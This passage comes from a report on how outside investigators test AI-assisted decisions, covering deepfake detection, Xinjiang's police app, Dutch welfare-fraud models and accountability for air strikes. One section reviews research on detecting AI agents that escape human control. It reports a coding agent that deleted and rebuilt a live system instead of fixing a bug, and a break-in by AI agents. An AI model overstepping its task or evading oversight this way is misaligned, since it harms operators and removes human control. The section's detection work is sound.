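| Diel and colleagues | People, on images, video, sound and text | 86,155 participants | 55.5 per cent correct overall, 57.3 per cent on video |
| Roca and colleagues | People, on images | More than 12,500 participants, about 287,000 answers | 62 per cent correct |
| Chandra and colleagues | Freely available detectors | 45 hours of video and 1,975 images | AUC 50 per cent lower on video and 45 per cent lower on images than in earlier tests |

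Guessing would give about 50 per cent in the first two rows. In the Microsoft quiz, people did best on portraits and struggled with landscapes. This suggests that they would do badly on satellite images, which have no faces or hands to reveal a fake.

Software has done better on satellite images, at least in the laboratory. For *Deep fake geography?*, Zhao, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a set of 8,064 images, half real and half generated, using Tacoma, Seattle and Beijing. They found that the fakes differed measurably from real images in colour, texture and sharpness. But the detector was trained on fakes made by the same kind of program as the fakes it was tested on. Chandra and colleagues' results show how far performance can fall when the fakes come from a different source, and image generators have improved greatly since 2021.

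Detection software can also mislead the people who use it. *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh, Epstein, Firestone and Picard, 2022) compared 15,016 participants with a leading deepfake video detector. The two were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. Seeing the detector's verdict made participants more accurate on average, but a wrong verdict often made them less accurate, as automation bias would predict.

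When fakes are rare, a detector can flag more genuine clips than fake ones, the same problem the radar software has in a lightly bombed town. Suppose an archive of 1,000 clips contains 20 fakes. A detector that catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine clips will flag 18 fakes and 49 genuine clips. An official who wants to discredit the archive could accurately report that the detector flagged each of those 49 genuine clips as fake.

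Content credentials are signed records of where a file came from and how it was edited. A camera or editing program attaches them, and anyone can check whether the signature still matches the file. The system depends on every device and platform that handles the file. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could be made to sign a picture it should not have. The next month the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video carrying credentials to eight social media platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was not real.

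Credentials are also of little use where investigators most need them. Hardly any phones in Minab would have signed a video, so a missing signature doesn't help establish whether a clip from there is genuine. If such phones became common, a signed record of the time, place and device could help police find the person who filmed, so a witness might reasonably remove it before posting. The investigator would then be left with an unsigned clip and a satellite image to compare it with.

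## Does the method work for AI-assisted decisions outside war?

Military strikes leave ruins, which give open-source investigators a place to start. Most AI-assisted decisions by police forces and public offices leave only a database entry and perhaps a letter to the person concerned. China's campaign against Uyghurs and other Muslims in the far-western region of Xinjiang left both kinds of trace. The government built detention camps visible on satellite images, and a computer system helped officials choose whom to detain. Outsiders found many of the camps using public material, but they needed a copy of police software and several leaks to learn how the selection worked.

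### Finding the camps in Xinjiang

Mass detentions in Xinjiang began in spring 2017, but in February 2018 a Chinese consul general was still denying that the camps existed. Adrian Zenz, a German researcher, used government documents to respond to the denial in *New Evidence for China's Political Re-Education Campaign in Xinjiang* (2018). The paper lists 73 procurement and construction notices worth about 680 million yuan ($108 million), nearly all from March 2017 or later. Many were for walls, barbed wire, watchtowers and reinforced doors, in several cases for places officially called vocational training centres. Job adverts for staff often listed no teaching requirement and a preference for police or army experience.

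A tender shows what a county planned to buy, but not whether it was built. Shawn Zhang, a law student in Canada, used details from the tenders to find the sites on satellite images. According to Radio Free Asia's *Growing Evidence Forced China to Acknowledge Xinjiang Political 'Re-education Camps'*, he had confirmed 59 camps and kept 16 others on a separate list until he could find documents for them.

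BuzzFeed News' *Blanked-Out Spots on China's Maps Helped Us Uncover Xinjiang's Camps* (2020) describes a search that started from censorship. In 2018 its team noticed that Baidu Maps, a Chinese service, showed a plain grey square over a known camp at one zoom level. They then worked through five steps:

1. They checked six known camps and found grey squares over five. The sixth had reportedly closed, though the team later learned that Baidu didn't blank out city centres.
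2. They counted the blanks across Xinjiang and found 5 million, many of them over military bases, power plants and mines.
3. They kept the 50,000 or so near towns and main roads, because a prison needs staff, electricity and water.
4. They compared 10,000 of these with recent images from other providers and learned what the new compounds looked like.
5. They searched the remaining counties for the same pattern.

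The team found 428 sites with features of prisons or detention centres. It believed 315 were part of the current campaign, of which 268 were new complexes and 47 were older pre-trial detention centres. Another 63 were older prisons, and 50 had closed or probably closed. It left out 14 sites that other researchers had named, because the satellite evidence for them was weak.

This method finds sites that look like those the searchers already recognise, so it probably missed some camps in converted schools. Other sources had identified or verified 92 of the facilities, 19 of them through visits, according to BuzzFeed News' *China Secretly Built A Vast New Infrastructure To Imprison Muslims*. For most of the others, the evidence is the team's reading of the images. Images also can't show how many people a compound holds. Zenz reached his upper estimate of just over a million detainees by extrapolating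 from a leaked document to the whole region.

### Taking the police app apart

Police in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which pools data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and sends officials the names of people it marks as suspicious. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes how the group got a copy of the system's phone app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The researchers had no password, so they never logged in or connected to the police servers. They read the app's source code and rebuilt many of its screens, which a person familiar with the app recognised.

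The code listed 36 types of people for officials to look out for and 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. Using too much electricity or staying abroad "too long" could also trigger an investigation. The app prompted officers to record details such as a person's height and blood type.

Much of the system appeared to run on simple rules. For example, the app prompted an officer to investigate if the driver of a car was not its registered owner. Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the central system used anything more advanced. James Mulvenon, an American expert on Chinese documents, told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) that it was a machine-learning platform that replaced human judgment, but the article includes no technical evidence. Source code is better evidence than an expert's description, although this code covered only the app. It is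 therefore still unclear whether these detentions were AI-assisted in the strict sense.

### What the leaks confirmed

In November 2019 ICIJ published the China Cables, a set of secret documents that included four police bulletins about IJOP from June 2017. According to one bulletin, the system produced 24,412 names of suspicious people in one week. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and formally arrested 706, together 67 per cent of those named. Officials couldn't find some of the others, and some had died but other people were still using their identity cards.

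The bulletin gives the rate at which people acted on the system's recommendations, a figure outsiders have never had for Maven. It also confirmed the link Human Rights Watch had drawn, from documents and interviews, between the app's alerts and the camps.

China's government called the documents "pure fabrication". Mulvenon thought they were authentic because they followed the official templates exactly, but a skilled forger could have copied the templates. A forger could also have read the analysis of the app, which had been public for six months.

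That objection is weaker against the Aksu List, a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees that a source in Xinjiang sent to Radio Free Asia in late 2018, before Human Rights Watch published the contents of the app. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) reports that the reasons for detention on the list included using L2TP, a networking tool, and Payeco, a payment service. Both names are obscure, and both also appear in the app's code. The date depends on Radio Free Asia's word and on the file's metadata, which someone could have changed.

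Human Rights Watch made several other checks:

| Check on the Aksu List | Result |
|---|---|
| Uyghurs abroad looked for relatives | They recognised 18 names |
| Nearly 200 identity numbers against an official blacklist | Two matched |
| 20 convicts' names in a database of court verdicts | None found |
| 27 Chinese mobile numbers on the messaging service WeChat | 14 found, most of them apparently Uyghurs from Aksu |
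| Two foreign phone numbers | One worked, and a listed woman's sister answered |

The phone call is the most convincing evidence. The spreadsheet recorded that the woman had received four calls from that number in March 2017, and her sister said police had questioned her about a relative abroad around the time the list gives for her detention.

Even with the app and the leaks, outsiders can't tell whether the software caused a particular detention. An official who had worked with IJOP told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that his area had arrest quotas, and that police met them by picking up drunkards and people who argued with neighbours. Later, overworked officials barely questioned some people before clearing them, asking leading questions and recording that all was well. In the military cases, the fear is that tired reviewers accept too many recommendations, but here tiredness apparently helped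 some suspects. This is one anonymous account, though former detainees also told the UN human rights office about quotas.

The UN human rights office used satellite images, official papers, leaked files and 40 interviews for its assessment of Xinjiang (OHCHR, 2022). It judged several leaks highly likely to be authentic but never relied on one as its only source for a finding. It concluded that police could automatically monitor and flag behaviour such as contacting people abroad. It cites Human Rights Watch's app analysis for this conclusion, so its agreement with Human Rights Watch is only partly independent.

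Xinjiang also shows that looking for errors can be the wrong approach. The system flagged people for lawful acts because officials had set it up to do so. A test of its accuracy might have found that it applied their rules correctly, which would not have helped the people in the camps.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

A wrongly flagged welfare recipient may not know that software was involved, and satellite images can't reveal it. From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and choose about 1,000 a year for fraud investigations. In some of these, officials visited people's homes and reportedly counted their toothbrushes. According to WIRED, the city paused the system after outside auditors found that people couldn't tell whether it had flagged them.

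Lighthouse Reports (2023), a European investigative newsroom, sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries to find such systems. Out of dozens of cities, only Rotterdam released a working model. The city first released the source code, the list of variables and its own evaluations, then the trained model file after a year of negotiation. It refused to release the training data and sent charts instead. Reporters found the actual records, without names, in the code behind the charts, where the city had accidentally disclosed them.

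Lighthouse Reports explains that the model used 315 pieces of information, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions and each correcting the errors of the trees before it, to produce a score between 0 and 1.

The reporters first compared the scores of real groups in the data, such as men and women. Then they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Any difference in scores had to come from the gender field, the only thing changed. The reporters treated the highest tenth of scores in the training data as "high risk".

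| Characteristic | Comparing real people | Changing only this characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch | Not given | 2.2 times as likely to be high risk as with good Dutch |
| Dutch requirement not passed | Almost twice as likely | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Being a parent | 1.7 times the expected share | 1.09 times, for one child |
| Being a woman | Slightly higher scores | 1.25 times as likely as a man |

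The gap for parents shrank because much of it came from other characteristics parents share, such as having been in a relationship. The gap for women grew because their other characteristics had partly hidden the effect of the gender field. Changing several fields at once had the largest effect. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be rated high risk as a single Dutch man.

WIRED, which worked on the investigation, reported that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender. The evidence is direct for gender but less so for ethnicity, because the model had no ethnicity field and the reporters used language as a proxy. Still, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards choosing people for investigation by language as indirect discrimination.

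Higher scores for one group don't by themselves show more mistakes about that group, because its members may break the rules more often. Rotterdam withheld the records of who had committed fraud, so the reporters couldn't check this. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21 per cent in a random sample. Age was the model's most important variable, yet the data included only 52 people under 27, where a fair sample would have had about 880. The reporters got mostly similar results with artificial data and other cut-off points, and the city had found bias in its own tests.

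The model also performed poorly. Rotterdam's evaluation found it 50 per cent more accurate than choosing people at random. If that refers to the share of investigations that found something, 1,000 random checks would catch about 210 people and 1,000 checks chosen by the model about 315, leaving 685 people investigated for nothing. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell called the model "essentially random guessing", which is a little harsh but close to the truth.

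Later accounts can exaggerate the findings of even good investigations. Feathers (2023) wrote in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that Rotterdam had used the model to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people. The model scored that many people, but at about 1,000 investigations a year, it can't have led to more than about 5,000 in its lifetime, and only some of those ended in a benefit cut.

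No outsider has been able to rerun Maven on a corrected target file for Minab, but Lighthouse Reports did the equivalent for every person in the Rotterdam data.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Rotterdam's code included a script to check for bias, but the city never ran it. France's social security agency, CNAF, told reporters it had never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Amsterdam tried much harder to avoid bias, leaving fields such as gender and nationality out of its model, Smart Check. Tests still showed the model wrongly flagged migrants more often, so the city gave some past cases more weight in training until the gap closed.

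The correction didn't last. In a live pilot in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city then dropped it. The new applicants probably differed from the people in the old investigations the city had used to tune the model. An auditor who tested the corrected model only on those old cases would have passed it.

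### When investigators have only the outputs

Outsiders can sometimes get a system's predictions without access to the system itself. In 2021 reporters at The Markup and Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million of the American policing program PredPol's crime predictions, which they had found on an unsecured server. The predictions fell more heavily on Black and Latino neighbourhoods, but they don't show whether officers went there or what they did.

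The US news organisation ProPublica had more evidence for its *Machine Bias* investigation of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. It could compare the scores with what the defendants went on to do. According to Lighthouse Reports, it found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk.

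COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in group A reoffend, and 300 of 1,000 in group B. In each group, the score labels 70 per cent of the reoffenders high risk, and 70 per cent of the people it labels high risk reoffend. It then wrongly labels as high risk 150 of the 500 people in group A who don't reoffend, or 30 per cent, but only 90 of the 700 in group B, or 13 per cent.

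A full audit needs both the model and the outcomes, and neither investigation had both. ProPublica had the outcomes, so it could count mistakes by group, but it couldn't change one field and rerun the program, as Lighthouse Reports could in Rotterdam. Lighthouse Reports didn't know who had committed fraud, so it couldn't count the program's mistakes.

### Spotting AI agents that act on their own

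AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can also do harm that nobody outside notices. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) propose using open-source methods to detect AI systems that have slipped out of human control. They interviewed 14 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and human rights investigation, listed 12 kinds of trace, and rated how easy each is to collect.

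| Trace | Ease of collection | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users post, showing manipulation or disobedience | High | High |
| Work that goes far beyond what the task needed | High | High |
| Procurement records and regulatory filings | High | Medium |
| Network traffic to the companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other servers | Low without a regulator's powers | High |
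| Activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low, because it is easy to imitate |

Using posted conversations is the most developed idea. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already used them to document hundreds of incidents through its Loss of Control Observatory. The paper's example of a failure to look for is from December 2025, when a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business had a routine bug to fix but instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

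Posts have the usual weaknesses of social media evidence. People share the strangest conversations, can easily edit screenshots, and may have prompted the model to misbehave. A rise in reports is also hard to interpret. If reports double while users triple, the rate per user falls by a third.

The paper is more optimistic about its priority methods than its own ratings justify. Bollinger and colleagues say these methods need no help from AI companies or security services, but network traffic is mostly visible to the cloud providers that carry it, and the paper rates hidden copies as hard to detect without a regulator's access. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that open sources alone can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that nobody had tested their framework on a confirmed incident. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is an obvious case to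 try.

### Getting inside a hidden decision

Public tenders, online maps and satellite images were enough to find many of the camps because the decision to detain people had changed the landscape. In the other cases, what investigators could test depended on how they got in:

| Case | Way in | What it let them test | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang police app | Copy of the software, later leaks | The criteria, and how often a flag led to detention | The central system |
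| Rotterdam | Records requests and an accidental disclosure | The effect of each characteristic on the score | Error rates by group |
| Amsterdam | Cooperation from the city | Whether the fix survived real use | How it would have done over several years |
| PredPol | Data on an unsecured server | Which neighbourhoods the predictions covered | What police did with most predictions |

Luck played a part in most of these cases. Reporters got Rotterdam's records through a mistake, and city officials later asked them to delete the records. Lighthouse Reports had planned to do so after publication. Deleting the records protects the people in them but stops anyone else from repeating the test on the same data.

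A simpler program is easier to check. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, more than a hundred Dutch municipalities scored benefit recipients with the "fraudescorekaart", a spreadsheet and script whose calculations reporters could reconstruct once they had a copy. It was much less sophisticated than Rotterdam's model, but it was used for two decades and in far more places, so it may have affected many more people.

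An auditor who has the model still needs a recipient's own file to explain why that person was investigated. Rotterdam also chose people at random and through themed checks, such as looking at all the young men in one neighbourhood, so being investigated didn't mean that the software had picked someone. With the 315 values from a person's file, the model and that year's cut-off score, an auditor could work out whether the software had picked that person. The auditor could then change the language field and see whether the person would have dropped off the list.

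## Do the findings lead to admissions, court rulings or redress?

Lighthouse Reports could rerun Rotterdam's fraud model, but it could not make the city apologise or pay compensation. Investigators who study air strikes also lack that power, though an armed force, a court or a parliament may take up the findings they publish. When one does, officials most often correct the record. Payments to families, punishments and new procedures are much rarer.

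### What the US military does with an outside report

During the war against Islamic State, the US-led coalition took reports of civilian deaths from anyone, including Airwars, journalists and its own pilots. A civilian harm assessment had roughly three steps:

1. Staff searched the strike log for a coalition strike near the reported place and time. If they found none, they closed the case.
2. If they found one, they reviewed the strike video and the target file, usually without leaving their base.
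3. A commander decided whether the strike had "more likely than not" killed civilians. If so, the military classed the report as credible.

True reports can fail at each step. Suppose outsiders send in 100 true reports, but the log is missing 30 of the strikes. In half of the remaining 70, the people killed were indoors, so the video shows no civilians. The military then accepts only 35 reports, and the official count is far too low even if nobody lied.

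The confidential assessments that The New York Times obtained show that the military did little to check the 1,311 reports. It classed about one in six as credible. Its staff visited a strike site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two.

Formal investigations went further, but most still relied on the military's own personnel. *In Search of Answers* (2020), a study by Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute and the non-profit Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), examined 228 US military investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Military investigators interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 per cent of cases and visited the site in 16 per cent. The United States had troops on the ground in many of those years, which makes site visits easier than in a war fought mostly from the air.

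The totals for Iraq and Syria are correspondingly far apart. According to Wilmot's *Benefit of the Doubt*, the United States admits that the coalition killed at least 1,437 civilians, while Airwars estimates between 8,000 and 13,000. If Airwars is right, the coalition has admitted between 11 and 18 per cent of the deaths. Other air forces may have caused some of the deaths Airwars counted, but the ground survey by Khan and Gopal suggests that remote monitors in Iraq missed more deaths than they reported in error.

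Outside investigators do better when a government publishes where it bombed. The Dutch government released the coordinates of every strike its pilots carried out in the campaign. Airwars reports that the release linked one more incident of civilian harm to the Netherlands, and that the public prosecutor opened a case. Families harmed by American or British strikes have no comparable list to search.

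### The 2022 reforms and the cuts that followed

Outside reporting has helped to change American procedure at least once. The Times began publishing the military's files in December 2021, a few months after the Kabul strike. In January 2022 the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm, and the Pentagon published it in August. Its eleven objectives included a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a common system for recording incidents, standard procedures for assessing them, and specialist staff in the commands that plan strikes. The reporting was not the only pressure for change, because Congress had already been asking for studies of the problem.

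Congress then wrote the centre into law, but that did not protect its staff. *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (Amnesty International USA, 2026) dates the cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm programmes to 2025, so the reforms lasted about two and a half years.

In September 2026 Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, introduced a resolution to impeach Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, partly over these cuts. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes the text, which accuses Hegseth of trying to repeal the legal requirements on civilian protection, removing the most senior military lawyers and dropping civilian protection from the National Defense Strategy. These are charges by a political opponent, though one from Hegseth's own party. The loss of staff is better documented,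 because the official who led the centre's civilian harm assessments has described it on the record.

### The British tribunal

Britain admits only one civilian death from its campaign against Islamic State, in a strike on 26 March 2018. In 2021 Airwars filed a freedom-of-information request for the documents behind that admission. The Ministry of Defence refused on grounds of national security, and Airwars took the case to a tribunal.

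Alexander Oliver, an official from the department that oversaw the strikes, gave evidence. According to the London Review of Books, lawyers asked him what standard of proof the military used for civilian casualties, and he said he did not have that information. When they asked whether he meant he could not answer in public, he confirmed that he did not know. The standard of proof decides how many deaths a ministry will admit. If it requires near certainty from drone video, a ministry could plausibly admit only one death in ten years, and that figure would not be evidence that the bombing was careful.

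In January 2026 the tribunal ruled for the ministry, and Airwars received none of the documents. Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm 'risks undermining public confidence'* reports that the judges still agreed with many of the group's arguments. They also made a useful criticism, finding that the lack of any published procedure "has the potential to undermine public confidence" in the process. Airwars is describing its own case, but it reports the defeat plainly.

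Three months later the ministry published a summary of an independent study of its policy on civilian harm, but the full study will stay secret. Airwars' *The UK Ministry of Defence admits it lacks tools to track* (2026) reports that Britain has no central register of incidents or allegations, no formal system for tracking them and no formal procedure for investigating them. Arrangements from Iraq and Afghanistan had fallen into disuse. The researchers finished the study in November 2025, two months before the ruling, so the ruling did not prompt the study, but it may have made publication harder to avoid.

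Without a register, the ministry can't calculate what share of allegations it accepts. The study recommends building one, writing down how investigations should work, estimating the cost of a more professional system, and using more open-source intelligence to examine strikes afterwards. If the ministry adopts these recommendations, its official process would include the methods of outside investigators who have criticised that process for years.

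### Payments and punishment

Armed forces sometimes make ex gratia payments, meaning they give money without accepting legal liability. A military does not pay for a death it denies, so the low acceptance rate limits payments too. Even accepted cases seldom lead to payment. The Times found fewer than a dozen condolence payments in its 1,311 files, and no finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon promised money to the family and disciplined nobody.

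Payments were more common in Afghanistan, where troops needed the goodwill of people living near their bases. The Independent cites a Washington Post investigation that put US condolence payments there at about $2 million over five years. The Independent also found 43 requests for British payments, all from Afghanistan, even though Britain had also flown strikes in Iraq and Syria for years. In 2020 the Pentagon made no ex gratia payments, although Congress had authorised up to $3 million a year.

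The family of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the student killed in al-Qaim, got the correction, but his brother told Airwars that the US military had paid nothing. The Pentagon's letter of January 2025 offered condolences but did not explain how he died or what would happen next. The Iraqi Red Crescent offered the family 250,000 dinars, about £141, towards repairs to their house.

Basim Razzo's case shows that an outside finding can lead to an admission and compensation when responsibility becomes clear. Bombs killed four of his relatives in Mosul in 2015, including his wife and daughter. The United States admitted the mistake and offered him $15,000, which he refused. In 2020, after it emerged that Dutch aircraft had dropped the bombs, the Netherlands paid him compensation that Dutch media put at about €1 million. He had spent years pursuing his case, and an American reporter had put it on a magazine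 cover, but few families have either advantage.

### What a court needs from open-source evidence

Lawyers usually judge open-source work against the Berkeley Protocol, a guide that the UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, first published in 2020. Nobody has to follow it, but a defence lawyer can use any departure from it to attack the evidence. An investigator who follows the protocol does the following for each item:

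- records the web address, the time of collection and the collector's name;
- saves the whole page, its source code, and any video or picture with its metadata;
- computes a hash, keeps the original untouched and works on a copy;
- checks the source, the content and the technical data, and writes down how;
- looks for evidence that would clear a suspect as well as evidence against them;
- collects no more personal data than necessary and considers the safety of the person who posted it.

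Bellingcat's Yemen team did much of this in 2019, before the protocol existed, but its search logs had gaps. A journalist could still publish a finding from an unlogged session. In court, the defence could use the gap to ask what else the investigator had seen and left out.

The standard of proof also rises as the consequences become more serious.

| Standard | Meaning | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
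| Reasonable grounds to believe | A careful person would conclude from reliable information that it happened | UN fact-finding missions; arrest warrants at the International Criminal Court (ICC) |
| More likely than not | More than a 50 per cent chance | US civilian harm assessments; most civil cases in Britain and the United States |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | Some American civil cases, such as fraud |
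| Beyond reasonable doubt | No other reasonable explanation remains | Criminal convictions |

The ICC requires reasonable grounds to believe that a person committed a crime before it issues an arrest warrant, "substantial grounds to believe" it before sending the case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt before convicting.

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran uses the lowest standard in the table, and the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) explains that this is normal for UN inquiries. The report, on the 2022 protests, drew on more than 38,000 pieces of evidence and 287 interviews. Iran answered only five of the mission's 36 requests for information, and never with the underlying documents. A body that can't compel anyone to hand over records would reach few conclusions if it needed proof beyond reasonable doubt. The lower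 standard also means that a trial over Minab, if there ever were one, could end in acquittal without contradicting the mission's finding.

A criminal case depends on several facts, and the doubts about each one accumulate. Suppose prosecutors are 95 per cent sure of each of five things: the place, the time, the weapon, who gave the order and what that person knew. If those doubts are independent, the chance that all five are right is 77 per cent. Open-source evidence is strongest on the first three. Prosecutors usually need documents, intercepted calls or insiders for the other two.

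### MH17, The Hague and slow-motion video

In November 2022, more than eight years after the crash of flight MH17, a Dutch court convicted three men of murdering the 298 people on board and sentenced them to life in prison. The court relied on photographs and videos of the missile launcher on the road in eastern Ukraine, many of which had first appeared on social media. Police and forensic experts had examined the images themselves instead of adopting Bellingcat's conclusions, and the judges rejected Russian claims that the videos were fake.

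The pictures showed where the launcher had been, but intercepted phone calls and mobile-phone location data connected particular men to it. The court acquitted a fourth man, Oleg Pulatov, because the evidence did not show that he had contributed to the launch. Open-source investigators can usually identify a launcher, and even a brigade, more easily than a guilty individual.

The judges thought the men had probably meant to hit a military aircraft, but that did not help them because, as irregular fighters, they had no legal right to shoot at anyone. The same mistake would matter much more in a case against American officers, because the law of war allows them to attack military targets. Prosecutors would have to prove that the officers knew the building was a school or recklessly ignored the risk.

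The Dutch court also ordered the three men to pay relatives more than €16 million. The judgment gave the families a clear public account of the crime, but they got hardly any redress from the men, none of whom was in custody. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible. By then Russia had left the court's system and said it would ignore the ruling.

ICC judges can admit online material after weighing its relevance and reliability against any unfairness to the accused. In August 2017 the court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, based largely on videos of executions posted on social media. He died in 2021 without facing trial, so no defence lawyer tested the videos in court.

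In 2016 the court convicted Ahmad al-Mahdi of destroying shrines in Timbuktu, after prosecutors combined satellite images with online videos. It later set reparations at €2.7 million. But al-Mahdi had pleaded guilty, so the method again went largely untested.

ICC judges have been much less welcoming when prosecutors use other people's reports in place of their own work. In 2013, they refused to send the charges against Laurent Gbagbo, the former president of Ivory Coast, to trial without more evidence, and expressed serious concern at how heavily the prosecution relied on press articles and reports from non-governmental organisations. A Bellingcat article can show a prosecutor where to look, but the prosecutor must then collect the video, find the person who filmed it and establish the remaining facts.

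Juries are a further complication in countries that use them. Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016), in *Slow motion increases perceived intent*, showed people real surveillance footage of a killing, either at normal speed or in slow motion. Those who saw it in slow motion were more likely to think the gunman had acted deliberately, apparently because he seemed to have more time to think. Displaying the true elapsed time reduced the effect but did not remove it.

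Investigators routinely slow down a clip to identify a missile, so the result is a reason to show a court the normal-speed version as well. The result may apply less to footage of a cruise missile, which shows no person deciding to fire. The experiment also did not test professional judges.

Courts can also rule on AI-assisted decisions without deciding whether the software made a mistake. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government using SyRI, a system that combined public records to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. Civil rights groups brought the case and did not have to find a wrongly flagged family to win it. The judges held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the state's secrecy prevented outsiders from checking how the system reached its results.

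No such route is currently open for Minab, because neither Iran nor the United States is a member of the ICC. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction for this period alone, but that would expose its own forces to prosecution for the same months, which included the aftermath of its crackdown on protesters.

### Minab: an inquiry without a published report

The American response to the Minab strike has been mostly political. Reuters reported on 5 March that an internal inquiry had found that US forces were probably responsible. Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school* notes that the official finding agreed with outsiders' earlier analyses. The administration has still not admitted the strike.

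The public statements below come mainly from The Jerusalem Post, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) and Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). The other column relies on unnamed officials cited in Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, and in DeCamp's summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

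| Date in 2026 | What officials said in public | What insiders say had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Hegseth: "we're investigating that" | Pentagon staff had known of US responsibility within hours |
| 10 March | The White House promises a full report | Two stages of damage assessment had pointed to US forces |
| 19 May | The head of Central Command says the inquiry is "coming to an end" | Central Command had had the findings since April |
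| 24 June | Trump: "I don't think it was us" | The same |
| 13 July | The Pentagon says the inquiry is "ongoing" | The same |
| 15 October | No release | Hegseth's advisers had told staff that the report would stay unpublished until after the elections |

President Trump went back and forth on whether the US was responsible. In June he said, "Mistakes are made," according to The Guardian's *Four Months After the Horrific Iran School Bombing, Fears Grow*. Later that month he denied US responsibility and told reporters he had not read the Pentagon's report (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible", but doubted there could ever be a conclusive report. He also suggested, without evidence, that pictures of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

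Cohen's report has the most important new information about the cause. Two sources said that senior commanders, in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war, had bypassed warnings in military databases for "expediency". The warnings said that information about targets in Iran was badly out of date. If that is true, the commanders may not have known the building was a school, but they knew they should not trust the file. That would support the UN mission's finding of recklessness better than anything outsiders could see on satellite images. It would also be a failure of human review that would have occurred whether or not software had recommended the school.

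According to the same report, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, almost always review all the imagery and other intelligence after a strike that attracts attention. By early July nobody had ordered such a review for Minab. One of Cohen's sources said that senior leaders did not want a repeat of 2025, when a similar review contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. The agency's director lost his job afterwards.

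A US official gave a different reason, saying that the separate inquiry was meant to replace the review and that agencies with a role in the strike should not investigate it. That objection is fair, since the Defense Intelligence Agency may have been responsible for the outdated entry, but it also applies to Central Command, which carried out the strike and then kept the findings.

### Congress and the withheld report

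Senators from both parties tried to force the report out through the annual defence bill. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) reports that the bill would stop Hegseth's office from spending more than 25 per cent of its travel money until he handed over unredacted investigations, with supporting documents, into Minab and several strikes in Yemen. The bill would also hold back travel money until the Pentagon released unedited video of US strikes on boats it accused of smuggling drugs. Lawmakers had already pressed for such video in the previous year's bill. Withholding travel money puts limited pressure on a defence secretary, who would be inconvenienced but could do without it.

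In July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified public account within a week and a plan to prevent a repeat. They noted that, by the Iranian toll, Minab would be the worst such incident involving US forces since the bombing of an Iraqi shelter in 1991. No report appeared within the week. According to the account DeCamp relays, by October the inquiry had been all but complete for several months. An unnamed former defence official told the BBC that the case was "unusually opaque", because such incidents are rarely complicated enough to justify so long a delay.

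The Democrats, who had promised to investigate Hegseth, won control of Congress in the elections on 3 November. Two days later, he called the war "courageous and historic" in a video message (Stewart, 2026, *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war*). Vice President JD Vance has said that the war lost Republicans their majorities. Minab was one of many complaints about the war, so the result is little evidence of how much the investigators' findings influenced voters.

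On 10 November the outgoing House voted 211 to 204 to send the impeachment articles to its Judiciary Committee, according to *House Republicans sidestep effort to impeach Hegseth* (Kime, 2026). *GOP House rejects Hegseth impeachment effort* (Santaliz, 2026) reports that this effectively ended the attempt for the current Congress.

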